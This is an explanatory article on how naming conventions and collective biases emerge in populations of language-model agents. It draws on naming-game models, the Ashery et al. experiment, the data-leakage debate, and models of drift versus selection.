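# Norms that emerge in AI agent populations without a single origin

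## What it means for a norm to have no single origin

Groups of AI agents that interact repeatedly can settle on a shared name, habit or judgement that nobody chose for the group. These agents run on language models, which are programs trained on a large body of writing to continue the text they receive. Other software gives the model instructions, passes it messages and carries out the actions it writes.

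*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports an experiment in which populations of 24 LLM agents formed a norm with no single origin. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Early encounters mostly failed, but eventually every agent in a population picked the same letter. No agent had proposed that letter as the standard, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

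A single origin for the letter would be one agent or event from which the norm spread, as an outbreak spreads from patient zero. In a population like this one, there may be no such agent, or knowing which agent it was may explain very little.

### Conventions and norms

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which each party does best by fitting its choice to the others' and more than one combination of choices would work. In his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect that the original caller would call back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well.

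The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition. A regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform if all but one do, and the same must be true of some alternative regularity that nobody could follow at the same time as the first. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

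The 24 agents could hardly meet that last demand, since their instructions did not tell them about any population. Philosophers had already raised a similar problem about people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because historical accident settled it and they could have learned another with comparable effort. A looser definition avoids this problem by treating a convention as a shared pattern of behaviour that people or agents follow because others do, where another pattern would have served as well.

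Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which self-interest conflicts with a joint gain. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, lists the conditions for such a norm. Enough people must know that a rule applies to the situation, and must prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with a penalty for breaking it. Someone cutting a cake might like the larger slice but still cut evenly, because others do so and expect the same. In its broad sense, "norm" covers any shared standard of behaviour in a population, including conventions and standards with moral or practical content.

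Both definitions depend on what people expect and prefer now, not on how the pattern began. Lewis writes that earlier successes can guide later ones even if they happened by luck, and that a follower need not remember any particular one. He doubted that he could cite a single occasion when he had seen someone drive on the right in the United States. An observer can therefore establish that a population has a convention without knowing anything about its origin.

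It is hard to establish whether a language model has expectations, so *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a purely behavioural definition of a norm. Under this definition, a norm is a regularity that agents keep going by affecting something that matters to one another's behaviour, such as a score, and similar communities must be able to settle on different regularities. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one water source share a habit but not a norm. Agents built on the same model can likewise share a habit because training put it into each of them separately. An investigator therefore has to check that the agents influenced one another before looking for a norm's origin in the population.

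### How one agent influences another

The model underneath an agent normally stays fixed while the agent works, so other agents can change an agent's behaviour only by changing the text it receives. They can do this through three main channels.

A message goes from one agent to another. A shared page, such as a wiki entry or a common file, remains available to any agent that opens it later. A stored memory is a note from earlier work that the software feeds back to the agent in a later step. In the 24-agent experiment, an agent saw its partners' choices only as entries in its memory of the last five encounters.

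These channels leave different evidence. A message has a known sender and recipient. Any number of agents may read a page, so an investigator can often establish only exposure, meaning what an agent could see before it acted, which may be more than it read. A memory can influence an agent long after it was recorded, and a summary may combine several sources into one line that names none of them.

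### The minimal naming game

The experiment with 24 agents builds on the naming game, a model in which randomly paired agents try to use the same name for something and remember how earlier attempts went. An early version appears in Steels's *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995). His simulated agents had to develop names for one another and words for directions such as "left" and "front". Each agent kept at most one word per meaning and was more likely to change a word that had worked less often.

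Steels printed extracts from a run with five agents. The first word to appear was "M I", which agent a-21 coined as a name for agent a-25. After 200 conversations, a-21 was still the only agent using it. After 500, the word had disappeared and a-21 was using "L E", a competing name that a-24 had used earlier. By then all five agents also called a-21 "T I", although none of them had a name for it after 200 conversations.

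In 2006 Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced the game to very little. Every agent keeps a list of words for one object, and all the lists start empty. At each turn chance picks a speaker and a hearer, who follow these rules:

- The speaker utters a word drawn at random from its list, or invents a new one if the list is empty.
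- If the hearer's list lacks the word, the attempt fails and the hearer adds the word.
- If the hearer's list contains the word, the attempt succeeds and both agents delete every other word.

Four agents, A to D, are enough to see it work. Suppose that chance produces the following five games.

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list | Chance that "dov" wins |
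|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | kip (new) | kip | kip | empty | empty | – |
| 2 | C to D | dov (new) | kip | kip | dov | dov | 50% |
| 3 | C to A | dov | kip, dov | kip | dov | dov | 69% |
| 4 | D to B | dov | kip, dov | kip, dov | dov | dov | 87% |
| 5 | A to B | dov | dov | dov | dov | dov | 100% |

The first four games fail and the fifth succeeds. The last column, calculated from the rules alone, gives the probability that all four agents end with "dov", across every way play could continue from that point. After game 2 the two words are in symmetrical positions, so the probability is 50%.

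In game 5, Agent A had both words and randomly chose to utter "dov". If it had uttered "kip", A and B would both have deleted "dov", and the population would have returned to exactly the same state as after game 2.

Larger populations behave the same way, but with more words. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) reports that a population of N agents invents N/2 different words on average. These words spread and accumulate in the agents' lists until successful games become common and the population converges rather suddenly on one word. The number of games needed to converge grows roughly as N to the power 1.5, so doubling the population multiplies it by about 2.8.

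The agents are certain to agree eventually. As Baronchelli and colleagues point out, from any state there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which would leave everyone with only that word. Because this chance keeps recurring, the probability of never reaching agreement is zero, though the proof doesn't show which word wins.

### Three senses of "no single origin"

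"No single origin" can mean that no agent in the population introduced the item that became the norm. In the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, every agent's instructions listed all ten letters from the start, so no agent introduced the winning one. The experimenters wrote the list, but they included the nine losing letters too. An item can also have no single introducer because several agents produced it independently.

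A norm can also lack a single origin when someone is known to have introduced it, if the introduction does not explain why it caught on. Agent C coined "dov", which became the norm, but agent A had coined "kip" a game earlier and "kip" disappeared. Bicchieri gives a human example in *The Rules We Live By*. Mary Quant is well known for introducing the miniskirt in the 1960s, but Bicchieri attributes its success to a critical mass of women wearing it, or to the mere perception of one, since most women would not have adopted it without the sense that it was in fashion.

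C is a cause of the norm, because without C there would have been no "dov". But that doesn't explain why "dov" won, since every losing word also had an agent that introduced it. A population of 24 playing the minimal game invents about twelve words, and all but one die out. The introducer is a better explanation when it did something the other introducers did not, such as refusing ever to switch.

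A pattern's origin may fully explain how it started but later stop explaining why it continues. Lewis describes four campers who agree that each will search for firewood in a different direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them. Each still goes in his usual direction because he expects the others to go in theirs.

In the remaining case, the item needed many partial contributions to spread. In the four-agent example, the chance of "dov" winning rose by about 19 points when C spoke to A, by 18 when D spoke to B, and by 13 when A drew "dov" from its list. None of these games would have been enough alone. The three figures depend on the order of play, so they are not fixed shares of the credit. If D had spoken to B first, D's game would have raised the chance by about 19 points and C's by 18. The agents also met the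 word in different encounters. Lewis similarly observed that drivers can all come to expect traffic on the right without having seen any of the same cars.

A norm can lack a single origin in more than one sense at once. "Dov" had a coiner, but the coining did not explain why the word caught on, and it also needed help from three different speakers.

### Four questions for a provenance log

A provenance log is a record of what each agent received, wrote and stored, with links from each item to those it drew on. For the four-agent game, the log would have five entries, each giving the speaker, the hearer, the word and the state of both lists. Entry 5 would link back to entry 3, where A acquired "dov", and to entry 4, where B did. Engineers can also make the log tamper-evident, so that anyone checking it can detect later changes. An investigator might use the log to try to answer four questions.

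1. **Who was first?** The log gives the answer directly if it is complete: A for "kip", C for "dov". If recording began at game 3, C would still appear to be the first user of "dov", and "kip" would show up in A's list, but the log would hold no record of who had coined either word.

2. **By what path did the norm spread?** Here the links matter. "Dov" went from C to A, and from C through D to B. With shared pages the path is less certain, because exposure does not prove that an agent read the relevant line or that the line made a difference.

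3. **How likely was it?** A log holds one history, while likelihood concerns the histories that could have followed instead. In some populations the answer is that nothing else could have won: Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that above a certain size, populations choosing between two words always agreed on the same one, if they reached agreement at all. Some philosophers would add that the answer bears on how conventional the outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor all treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely an outcome was to emerge.

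4. **What rule of behaviour produced it?** The words themselves may not settle this. Suppose that the log held only who spoke to whom and what they uttered. The five games would then fit the naming-game rules, but they would fit equally well a rule by which every agent simply repeats the last word it heard. Under that simpler rule "dov" had a 75% chance after game 3 and had already won after game 4, and A's choice in game 5 was no choice at all.

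The third and fourth questions are therefore linked, because the likelihood of an outcome depends on the rule. In this toy case, recording the lists as well as the words would distinguish the two rules, because A's list still contained "kip" after game 3. A language model has no such list to inspect, and its behaviour may depend on anything in the text it received. Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs from working systems to reconstruct the state at a chosen moment and rerun it without the channels through which the agents reward or penalise one another. If the regularity then disappears, those rewards and penalties were sustaining it.

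## Twenty-four language-model agents agree on a name

Ashery and colleagues published their experiment in *Science Advances* on 14 May 2025. Populations of every model they tried settled on a single letter, and some letters won far more often than others. Explaining the norm's origin therefore requires explaining both why the agents agreed at all and why they agreed on that letter.

### The agents' instructions

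Before each choice, the software gave the agent a prompt describing a "multi-round partnership game" in which Player 1 and Player 2 would meet for 100 rounds, although the partner actually kept changing. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt then listed the encounters the agent remembered and ended with a question about which letter Player 1 should play.

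The experimenters reshuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter, so no letter could win by being listed first. They used four models: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All agents in a population ran on the same model. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures come from systems several generations old.

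Populations of every model except Llama 2, the least advanced, had a shared letter by population round 15. Flint and colleagues' follow-up defines a population round as a number of encounters equal to the number of agents, so 15 rounds for 24 agents is 360 encounters, or about 30 per agent. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, although any two agents were much less likely to meet twice in the larger populations. Populations choosing among all 26 letters also agreed.

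### Letters that win too often

The agents settled on some letters much more often than the roughly one run in ten expected if all ten letters were interchangeable. The favourites differed from model to model.

The obvious explanation is that the agents already shared a preference before they interacted, and in one case they did. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their populations systematically settled on "A", and agents with empty memories already picked "A" far more often than any other letter. Training had given each agent this preference separately, and their interactions only confirmed it.

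The list of ten letters did not include "A". To look for weaker preferences, the experimenters asked agents with empty memories for a first move thousands of times. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose among the ten letters about evenly, with differences that chance could explain, but their populations still favoured certain letters. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 made uneven first choices, but these did not reliably predict which letters would win.

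Ten letters produce too many possible memories to follow one by one, so the experimenters cut the list to two, Q and M.

| Model | First moves choosing M | Runs won by M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first-move figures differs significantly from an even split. If anything, Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q in their first moves, but they settled on M in every run. This is a collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' initial preferences would predict.

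The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had no bias towards either of these two letters, since a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3 populations also chose X over Y in all 40 runs and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40, but they chose F over J in only 24, a result chance could easily produce.

### How M pulls ahead

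The experimenters examined Llama 3.1 most closely. An agent with an empty memory plays M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

By its second encounter, the agent has one result in memory. If the letters matched, it plays the same letter again 99.4% of the time. If they differed, it switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Q and M are about equally likely to be the letter it keeps or switches to, so neither gains much. Averaged over the four possible memories, the agent plays M 48.7% of the time, and Q's slight lead is again no larger than chance could explain.

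A preference between the letters first appears at the third encounter. Eight memories are now likely, and they form four pairs in which swapping Q and M turns one memory into the other. An agent with no preference would respond to both memories in a pair the same way, but with the letters swapped. This table, rearranged from the published probabilities, compares the two responses in each pair.

| First two encounters | Next move | When that move means playing M | When that move means playing Q |
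|---|---|---|---|
| Failed with one letter, then with the other | Switch to the latest partner's letter | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched, then failed with the same letter | Switch to the latest partner's letter | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed, switched, then matched | Keep the letter | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched twice with the same letter | Keep the letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that plays Q while its partner plays M, then switches to M while its next partner plays Q, has failed twice. It has played each letter once, seen each letter once and lost 100 points. If it switched after every failure, it would go back to Q, but it does so only 45.1% of the time.

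Another agent has the same memory, but with M and Q swapped. It began with M, switched to Q and has just met a partner playing M. It switches back to M 84.8% of the time.

Every row favours M. The eight memories are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives M 56.3% of third moves. Agents that failed twice account for nearly four-fifths of M's lead over an even split.

A lead of six percentage points produces a larger gap in successes, because two agents must play the same letter to succeed. If all 24 agents were making their third move, about 13.5 of them would play M on average, instead of 12. Two agents choosing independently at these rates would both play M 32% of the time and both play Q 19% of the time, so M would produce about 1.7 times as many successes as Q. An agent almost always keeps a letter that has just worked, so later agents meet M more often, succeed with it more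 often and keep it. The population ended on M in all 40 runs.

Ashery and colleagues note that a forecast of the winner based on the second encounter would have been wrong, since Q was then slightly ahead. They also consider the 56.3% a conservative estimate, because in a real run some agents making their third move meet partners with longer histories, who are even more likely to play M.

### The origin of M's advantage

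No agent in these runs is a good candidate for the norm's origin. Some agent must have played M first, but, as with "dov" in the four-agent game, being played first does not explain why M won. All the agents run on the same model, so M would still be the favourite if any one of them were replaced with a fresh copy at the start. The agents also exchanged only letters, so none of them could have persuaded the others with an argument for M.

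The agents' response rule, meaning the probability of each choice given each possible memory, favours M. The rule was in place before the first encounter, but first moves don't reveal its asymmetry because an agent with an empty memory treats the two letters alike. The asymmetry affects choices only once agents have memories such as two failures in a row, which they acquire during a run by interacting with one another.

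A favourite arises differently in the minimal naming game, where agents follow a symmetrical rule and a researcher who wants a favourite word has to give them a fixed preference for it. According to Flint and colleagues, such a model can amplify an existing preference but cannot reverse it or create one from neutrality, whereas their language-model populations did all three. With the words "her" and "his", agents on four models had nearly identical first-move tendencies, but populations of two models converged on "her" and those of the other two on "his".

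An agent's response rule depends on both the model and its prompt. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) warns that any choice of wording in a prompt can bias an agent's responses. Ashery and colleagues tried two other versions of their instructions, one in bullet points and one in continuous prose, and found collective biases with both.

They also tested whether the asymmetry came from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They repeated the memory test on a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned, using two random strings of letters and digits as names. The model first chose between them almost evenly. After one encounter, it chose one string 63% of the time on average, so fine-tuning is not necessary for this kind of bias. The model also followed a much looser rule, repeating the less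 favoured string only 47% of the time after both players had matched on it.

When a population mixes models, the model each agent uses can partly explain which name wins. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in mixed groups playing the naming game, the stronger model's convention takes over. Language models tend to repeat whichever name is in the majority in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. Differences between models can't explain the winner in the populations of Ashery and colleagues, where all 24 agents used the same model.

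### What one run's log would contain

A complete log of one run with Q and M would show which agent played M first, how M reached the others, when it took the lead, and which agents had failed twice just before that.

The log would preserve the early failures that gave M its lead. Once the population has agreed for long enough, every agent's memory contains five matches on M and nothing else, so an investigator who examined only the final agents would find no trace of those failures.

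But even with a complete log of the run, nobody could tell that the rule was lopsided. About a quarter of agents fail in both of their first two encounters. In a population of 24, that is six agents, or about three for each of the two mirror-image memories. If two of three agents switched in one group and one of three in the other, nobody could tell whether the difference was real or due to luck. The same memory may not recur later in the run, because memories grow longer as the game goes on.

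The agents' stated reasons would not help much either. The prompt asked for the letter before the reason so that the reasoning could not influence the choice. The experimenters also left almost no room for a reason by limiting each answer to six tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

Repeating the run helps test whether the agents favour one name. If neither name had an advantage, M would win a single run half the time, but the same name would win six runs in a row only about 3% of the time. For Llama 3.1, a handful of runs is therefore enough to suspect that M has an advantage, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 runs did not settle whether it does. However many runs an investigator collects, counting the winners can only establish that there is a favourite.

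To find the rule, researchers have to write a memory into the prompt, whether or not any agent ever had it, and record how the model responds. With two words and a memory that holds up to five encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues read the probability of each word from the model's output scores instead of sampling thousands of answers. They then ran simulated agents that drew their choices from these stored probabilities, and the results closely matched those of live models.

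The match is good evidence that the response rule and the random pairings are enough to produce the outcome. But the winner isn't obvious from the list of probabilities, as the misleading second encounter shows. Predicting it requires working out which memories the agents will form, by simulation or mathematics.

### The objection that the models already knew the game

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) proposed a different origin for the agreement eleven days after the experiment appeared. Data leakage occurs when a model is tested on material that was in its training data. Researchers have written about coordination games for decades, and language models have presumably been trained on much of that work. The agents might therefore recognise the game and reproduce the outcome described there. The agreement would then originate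 in the training data, and the 24 agents would have contributed very little.

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognized the game by giving them its instructions and asking each model three questions, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted the final convergence. The answer that Barrie and Törnberg print in full, from GPT-4.1, describes a coordination game and the formation of social conventions but doesn't mention the naming game.

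Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the simulation code. They write that after a match, agents cut their list of words down to the one that matched, which makes further success with it more likely. They consider it trivial that a model then picks the word again.

Barrie and Törnberg do not think that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognise its structure under unfamiliar symbols. Researchers would need strict control over the training data or a truly new game, which would also have to be of some scientific interest. Barrie and Törnberg mention methods for examining a model's internal workings as a promising but unproven alternative. They add that people pose a similar problem, because economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium that theory predicts in coordination games.

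### The reply

The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded in June with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, which starts from the critics' own evidence. GPT-4.1 had predicted that two players would keep their first successful choice for the rest of the game. That strategy works well for two players who always meet each other, but in a population different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. The experimenters asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player.

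Flint Ashery and colleagues' other main argument is that recognising a coordination game does not tell an agent which letter to choose, since nothing in the theory makes M better than Q. They complain that the critics hardly discuss collective bias. They also cite Llama 3.1 populations that began in complete agreement on Q and moved to M without any outside push, although the textbook advice is to stay with an established convention. A committed minority of agents that always use one option, whatever the others do, could also overturn agreement.

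The complaint about discarded words does not matter much. The reply defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game, but the follow-up by Flint and colleagues gives stronger evidence. Its simulated agents discard only encounters older than the last five and choose between both words every time, yet they still reach agreement and still favour some words over others.

### What each side establishes

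Barrie and Törnberg have a reasonable case about the agreement itself. Repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure are sensible moves in a coordination game, and a model could easily have learned them from people's descriptions of such games. It is unsurprising that agents that behave this way reach a consensus, and the consensus alone does not show that they would have discovered the moves themselves.

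Their test is weaker evidence about what the agents were doing during the game, because a model that can describe a game when asked may not use that description when it plays. Llama 3.1 agents did not stick with their first successful letter. After a match and then a failure, they dropped that letter 84% or 94% of the time, depending on which letter it was. Ashery and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner.

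Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, later ran five classic experiments, including a naming game with 24 agents and ten names, on twelve openly available models. A model's ability to name an experiment from its instructions did not predict its behaviour.

The same study also partly supports the critics. Six of the models reached agreement as early as the measurement could detect, and in the five cases with detailed records, all of the first twenty encounters were matches. The agents had all seen the names in the same order and were choosing the first one, which Bin Tareaf initially interpreted as pure recall. When each agent received its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 encounters instead of 50, though they still settled on the same name. This showed that the agents shared a preference for the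 name itself, much as Llama 3 agents did for "A", but that some negotiation took place once the order varied. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to reward mismatches, the tendency to form a convention did not reverse, which is hard to reconcile with agents working out their choices from the payoffs.

The leakage explanation accounts least well for collective bias. Barrie and Törnberg write in their abstract that the models "simply reproduce conventions they already encountered during pre-training". But the published theory of the naming game gives equivalent names equal chances, so a model repeating that theory should have no favourite. Ashery and colleagues found favourites even between random six-character strings, though they had checked that first moves were split almost evenly. The training data is very unlikely to have contained a convention for choosing between those strings.

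Despite this reply, training remains part of the explanation. A model's responses all come from its training in some way, and so does the difference between 84.8% and 45.1%. The spontaneous move from Q to M shows that the agents were not following the standard advice, but a learned preference for M would also produce that move. Anagnou and Salge add that the experimenters supplied the reward for matching. In their view, the study shows that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one.

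Training can therefore explain the rule without the norm having been in the training data. How training produced the asymmetry is still unknown. Flint and colleagues suggest that patterns in the training text, later fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt probably all contribute to individual agents' initial preferences, but they could not separate their effects.

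## When the winning name is chance and when it is bound to win

Llama 3 populations chose M over Q in all 40 runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations split 26 to 14. Whether chance decides the winner depends partly on how strongly the agents' response rule favours one name and partly on how many agents there are. A preference that hardly matters among 8 agents can settle the outcome among 800.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why with a mathematical model, Quantized Simplex Gossip. The model separates two forces that change how popular each name is. Neutral drift is change through chance sampling alone, and selection is change that happens because something systematically favours one name.

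### How chance breaks a perfect tie

Each agent in the model holds a probability for every available name. At each step, two agents are picked at random, one to speak and one to listen. The speaker draws a name according to its probabilities and sends it. The listener then moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards certainty in that name, while the speaker's stay the same. Agents get no reward for matching names.

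Suppose eight agents are choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", all of them start at 50% for each, and α is 0.5. The first speaker says "Dog". Its listener moves halfway from 50% to 100%, which is 75%, and the population average rises from 50% to 53.1%. The next speaker is slightly more likely to say "Dog", even though no agent preferred it at the start, because the listener treated the first speaker's arbitrary choice as evidence.

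The tie breaks because the speaker has to send one name. If it could send its full probabilities, "50% Dog, 50% Cat", the message would match the listener's own probabilities, and the population would stay tied.

"Dog" is still far from certain to win. Agents are now more likely to say "Dog", but a "Dog" message moves the listener less than a "Cat" message would, and the two effects cancel exactly. The average share of "Dog" therefore follows a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. The steps shrink as the agents become more certain and stop only when all of them are certain of the same name, so the walk tends to end in agreement.

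The random walk also explains how long agreement takes. One message changes the average share by at most α/N, where N is the number of agents. A random walk with steps of that size needs roughly (N/α)² steps to cover a fixed distance, so the number of messages grows with N squared. To make this precise, Tanaka squares the average probability of each name and adds up the squares. The total, U, is 1/K in a perfect tie between K names and 1 in full agreement. The number of messages before U reaches a chosen level U* is approximately

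t ≈ (mN²/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K) / (1 − U*)]

where m is the number of names in each message, so far one. For 24 agents with two names, α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, this gives about 3,700 messages. A population of 48 would need four times as many in total and twice as many per agent. Longer messages slow the process down, because several draws together represent the speaker's real probabilities better than one draw does and so add less noise.

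### Pure copying

When α is 1, the listener abandons its own view and adopts whatever name it hears. Once every agent has listened at least once, each holds exactly one name, and the population is certain to agree eventually. Each name's chance of winning then equals its current share.

Suppose three of eight agents hold "Dog" and the other five hold "Cat". The chance that the next message turns a "Cat" agent into a "Dog" agent is 3/8 × 5/7, and the chance of the opposite change is 5/8 × 3/7, which is the same number. The expected share of agents holding "Dog" therefore stays at 3/8 however long the game lasts. At the end, either all the agents hold "Dog" or none do, so the probability that "Dog" wins must be 3/8.

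By the same reasoning, "dov" has a 75% chance of winning the four-agent game when agents repeat the last word they heard, because three of the four agents held it at that point. Under pure copying, each agent's name also has exactly one source, so an investigator can trace it back from agent to agent.

When α is below 1, agents never become completely certain. Tanaka does not prove that such populations must agree, but one name tends to win in each simulation run.

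### What a slight preference adds

Now suppose that every speaker leans slightly towards one name. In Tanaka's model a bias of size h multiplies the odds of saying the favoured name by e to the power h. With h = 0.01, an undecided speaker says the favoured name 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. Starting from a tie between two names, the favoured name wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

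where exp(x) means e to the power x. The table gives the results for h = 0.01, α = 0.5 and m = 1.

| Agents | mNh/α | Chance that the favoured name wins, by the formula | With a rough correction for differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 54% | 52% |
| 50 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 800 | 16 | over 99.99% | 99.97% |

The bias pushes the population in the same direction with every message, while the effects of chance go both ways and largely cancel out. A larger population needs more messages to agree, so the bias has longer to take effect. Tanaka puts the crossover from neutral drift to selection at about α/(mh) agents, which is 50 in this example. With a larger α, the population agrees sooner, so a slight bias has less time to take effect.

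The formula assumes that the agents' probabilities stay close together. With α = 0.5 they spread out quickly, and a slight bias has little effect on an agent that is already nearly sure of one name. When this spread is included, the model's rules give an exponent roughly 1 − α times as large, which produces the last column. The correction also fits pure copying, where the bias should stop mattering once each agent holds only one name and has no choice left to influence.

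An early lead matters much less in a large population. If all the agents start with a 10% probability of saying the favoured name, the corrected formula gives that name an 11% chance of winning among 8 agents and about an 80% chance among 800.

### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka ran two-name games with GPT-4o, using "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. The formula predicts this pattern, but the games don't test its exact numbers. Predicting where the crossover should fall would require separately measuring the strength of GPT-4o's built-in preference for "Cat".

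The scaling tests ran populations of 2 to 32 agents on both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, with three meaningless five-letter strings as names. Each agent remembered the last ten names it had heard and received no reward. For each model, a single value of α fit the growth of agreement at every population size N. The initial growth rate of U was roughly proportional to 1/N², and the number of messages needed for agreement grew roughly as N².

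Each combination of model and population size had only five trials. Each trial stopped after 30 messages per agent, and the timing results leave out trials in which the agents had not agreed by then. Larger populations need more messages per agent, so this probably excludes more of their slow trials and makes their agreement look faster than it was.

Other experiments found weaker growth. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, which used nearly the same game with mixed models, the number of messages grew as N to the power 1.3 or 1.4. Going from 3 agents to 24 multiplied the number of messages by 14 to 19, whereas N² growth would have multiplied it by 64. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* reports average exponents between about 1.3 and 1.6 for three small open models. Only Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached an exponent of 2, at its highest randomness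 setting. In that study, the language model only answered yes or no to adding a proposed word to its list. Populations ranged from 50 to 150 agents, so the exponents may not hold for much larger groups.

A likely reason for the faster agreement is that language models often choose the most common name in their memory more often than its share would predict. If 60% of an agent's memory is one name, the agent may say that name 80% of the time. In a related finding, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, report that the choices of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fitted a rule of matching partners' recent plays better than one of repeating whatever had earned the most points.

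Amplifying the majority helps whichever name is ahead, so a population doesn't need a random walk to reach agreement. It favors no particular name, and chance still decides a perfectly even contest. But chance matters mostly in the early encounters, because a name that reaches 60% of the population has a better than 60% chance of winning.

*Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes building systems from many small language models, asks whether such agreement results from inference or chance. If neutral drift decides the outcome, the population's confident conclusion is noise. According to the paper, the correct option reliably wins once biases or evidence are strong enough to outweigh the noise. This is true only if the biases or evidence favour the correct option. Selection amplifies an unfounded preference just as effectively, and in a naming game no name is correct.

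### Group-size thresholds and basins of attraction

Flint and colleagues looked for the group size at which chance stops mattering, using eleven pairs of words and four models. With "short" and "tall", Llama 3.1 populations of two or more agents always chose the same word. With "Black" and "White", populations of Alibaba's QwQ-32B could settle on either word until they had about 10,000 agents. The researchers simulated the large populations using each model's stored response probabilities.

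The change between these extremes is gradual. As populations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew, "African" won 63% of runs, then 72%, 98% and finally 100%.

Population size can also change which word a population favours. Llama agents with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Neither a fixed bias like Tanaka's h nor a fixed preference in the minimal naming game can produce this reversal.

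To explain the thresholds, Flint and colleagues calculated what would happen in an infinitely large population. They described its state by the fraction of agents holding each of the 1,365 possible memories. In such a population, chance cancels out, so the starting state and the response rule determine everything that follows. Usually, one of the two words ends up filling every agent's memory.

The basin of attraction of an end state is the set of starting states that lead to it. A new population, in which every agent's memory is empty, starts in one of the two basins. In a small population, a few lucky matches can move it into the other. Luck has less effect as the population grows, and in a large enough population no run switches basins.

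Many populations could nevertheless sustain the losing word if they reached agreement on it. Flint and colleagues tested this by calculating whether a small disturbance to agreement on each word would fade or grow. For GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, the disturbance would fade for both words in all eleven pairs, so either word could last as a convention. For Llama, agreement on the losing word was unstable in seven pairs, including "American" and "Mexican". If a Llama population had agreed on "American", the losing word, a few uses of "Mexican" would multiply until the population abandoned "American".

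Populations do not always agree. Large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", never settled on either word.

An outcome called "deterministic" because it occurred in every run may still have exceptions. A thousand runs without an exception are compatible with an exception rate of up to about 0.3%. In Tanaka's formula, the favoured name's chance of winning approaches 100% but never reaches it.

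### Who meets whom

In all these populations any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents with the same stored response probabilities on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Each agent could meet only its neighbours. For 42 combinations of model and word pair, every population reached agreement on every network. For 40 of these combinations, the same word won most runs on every network.

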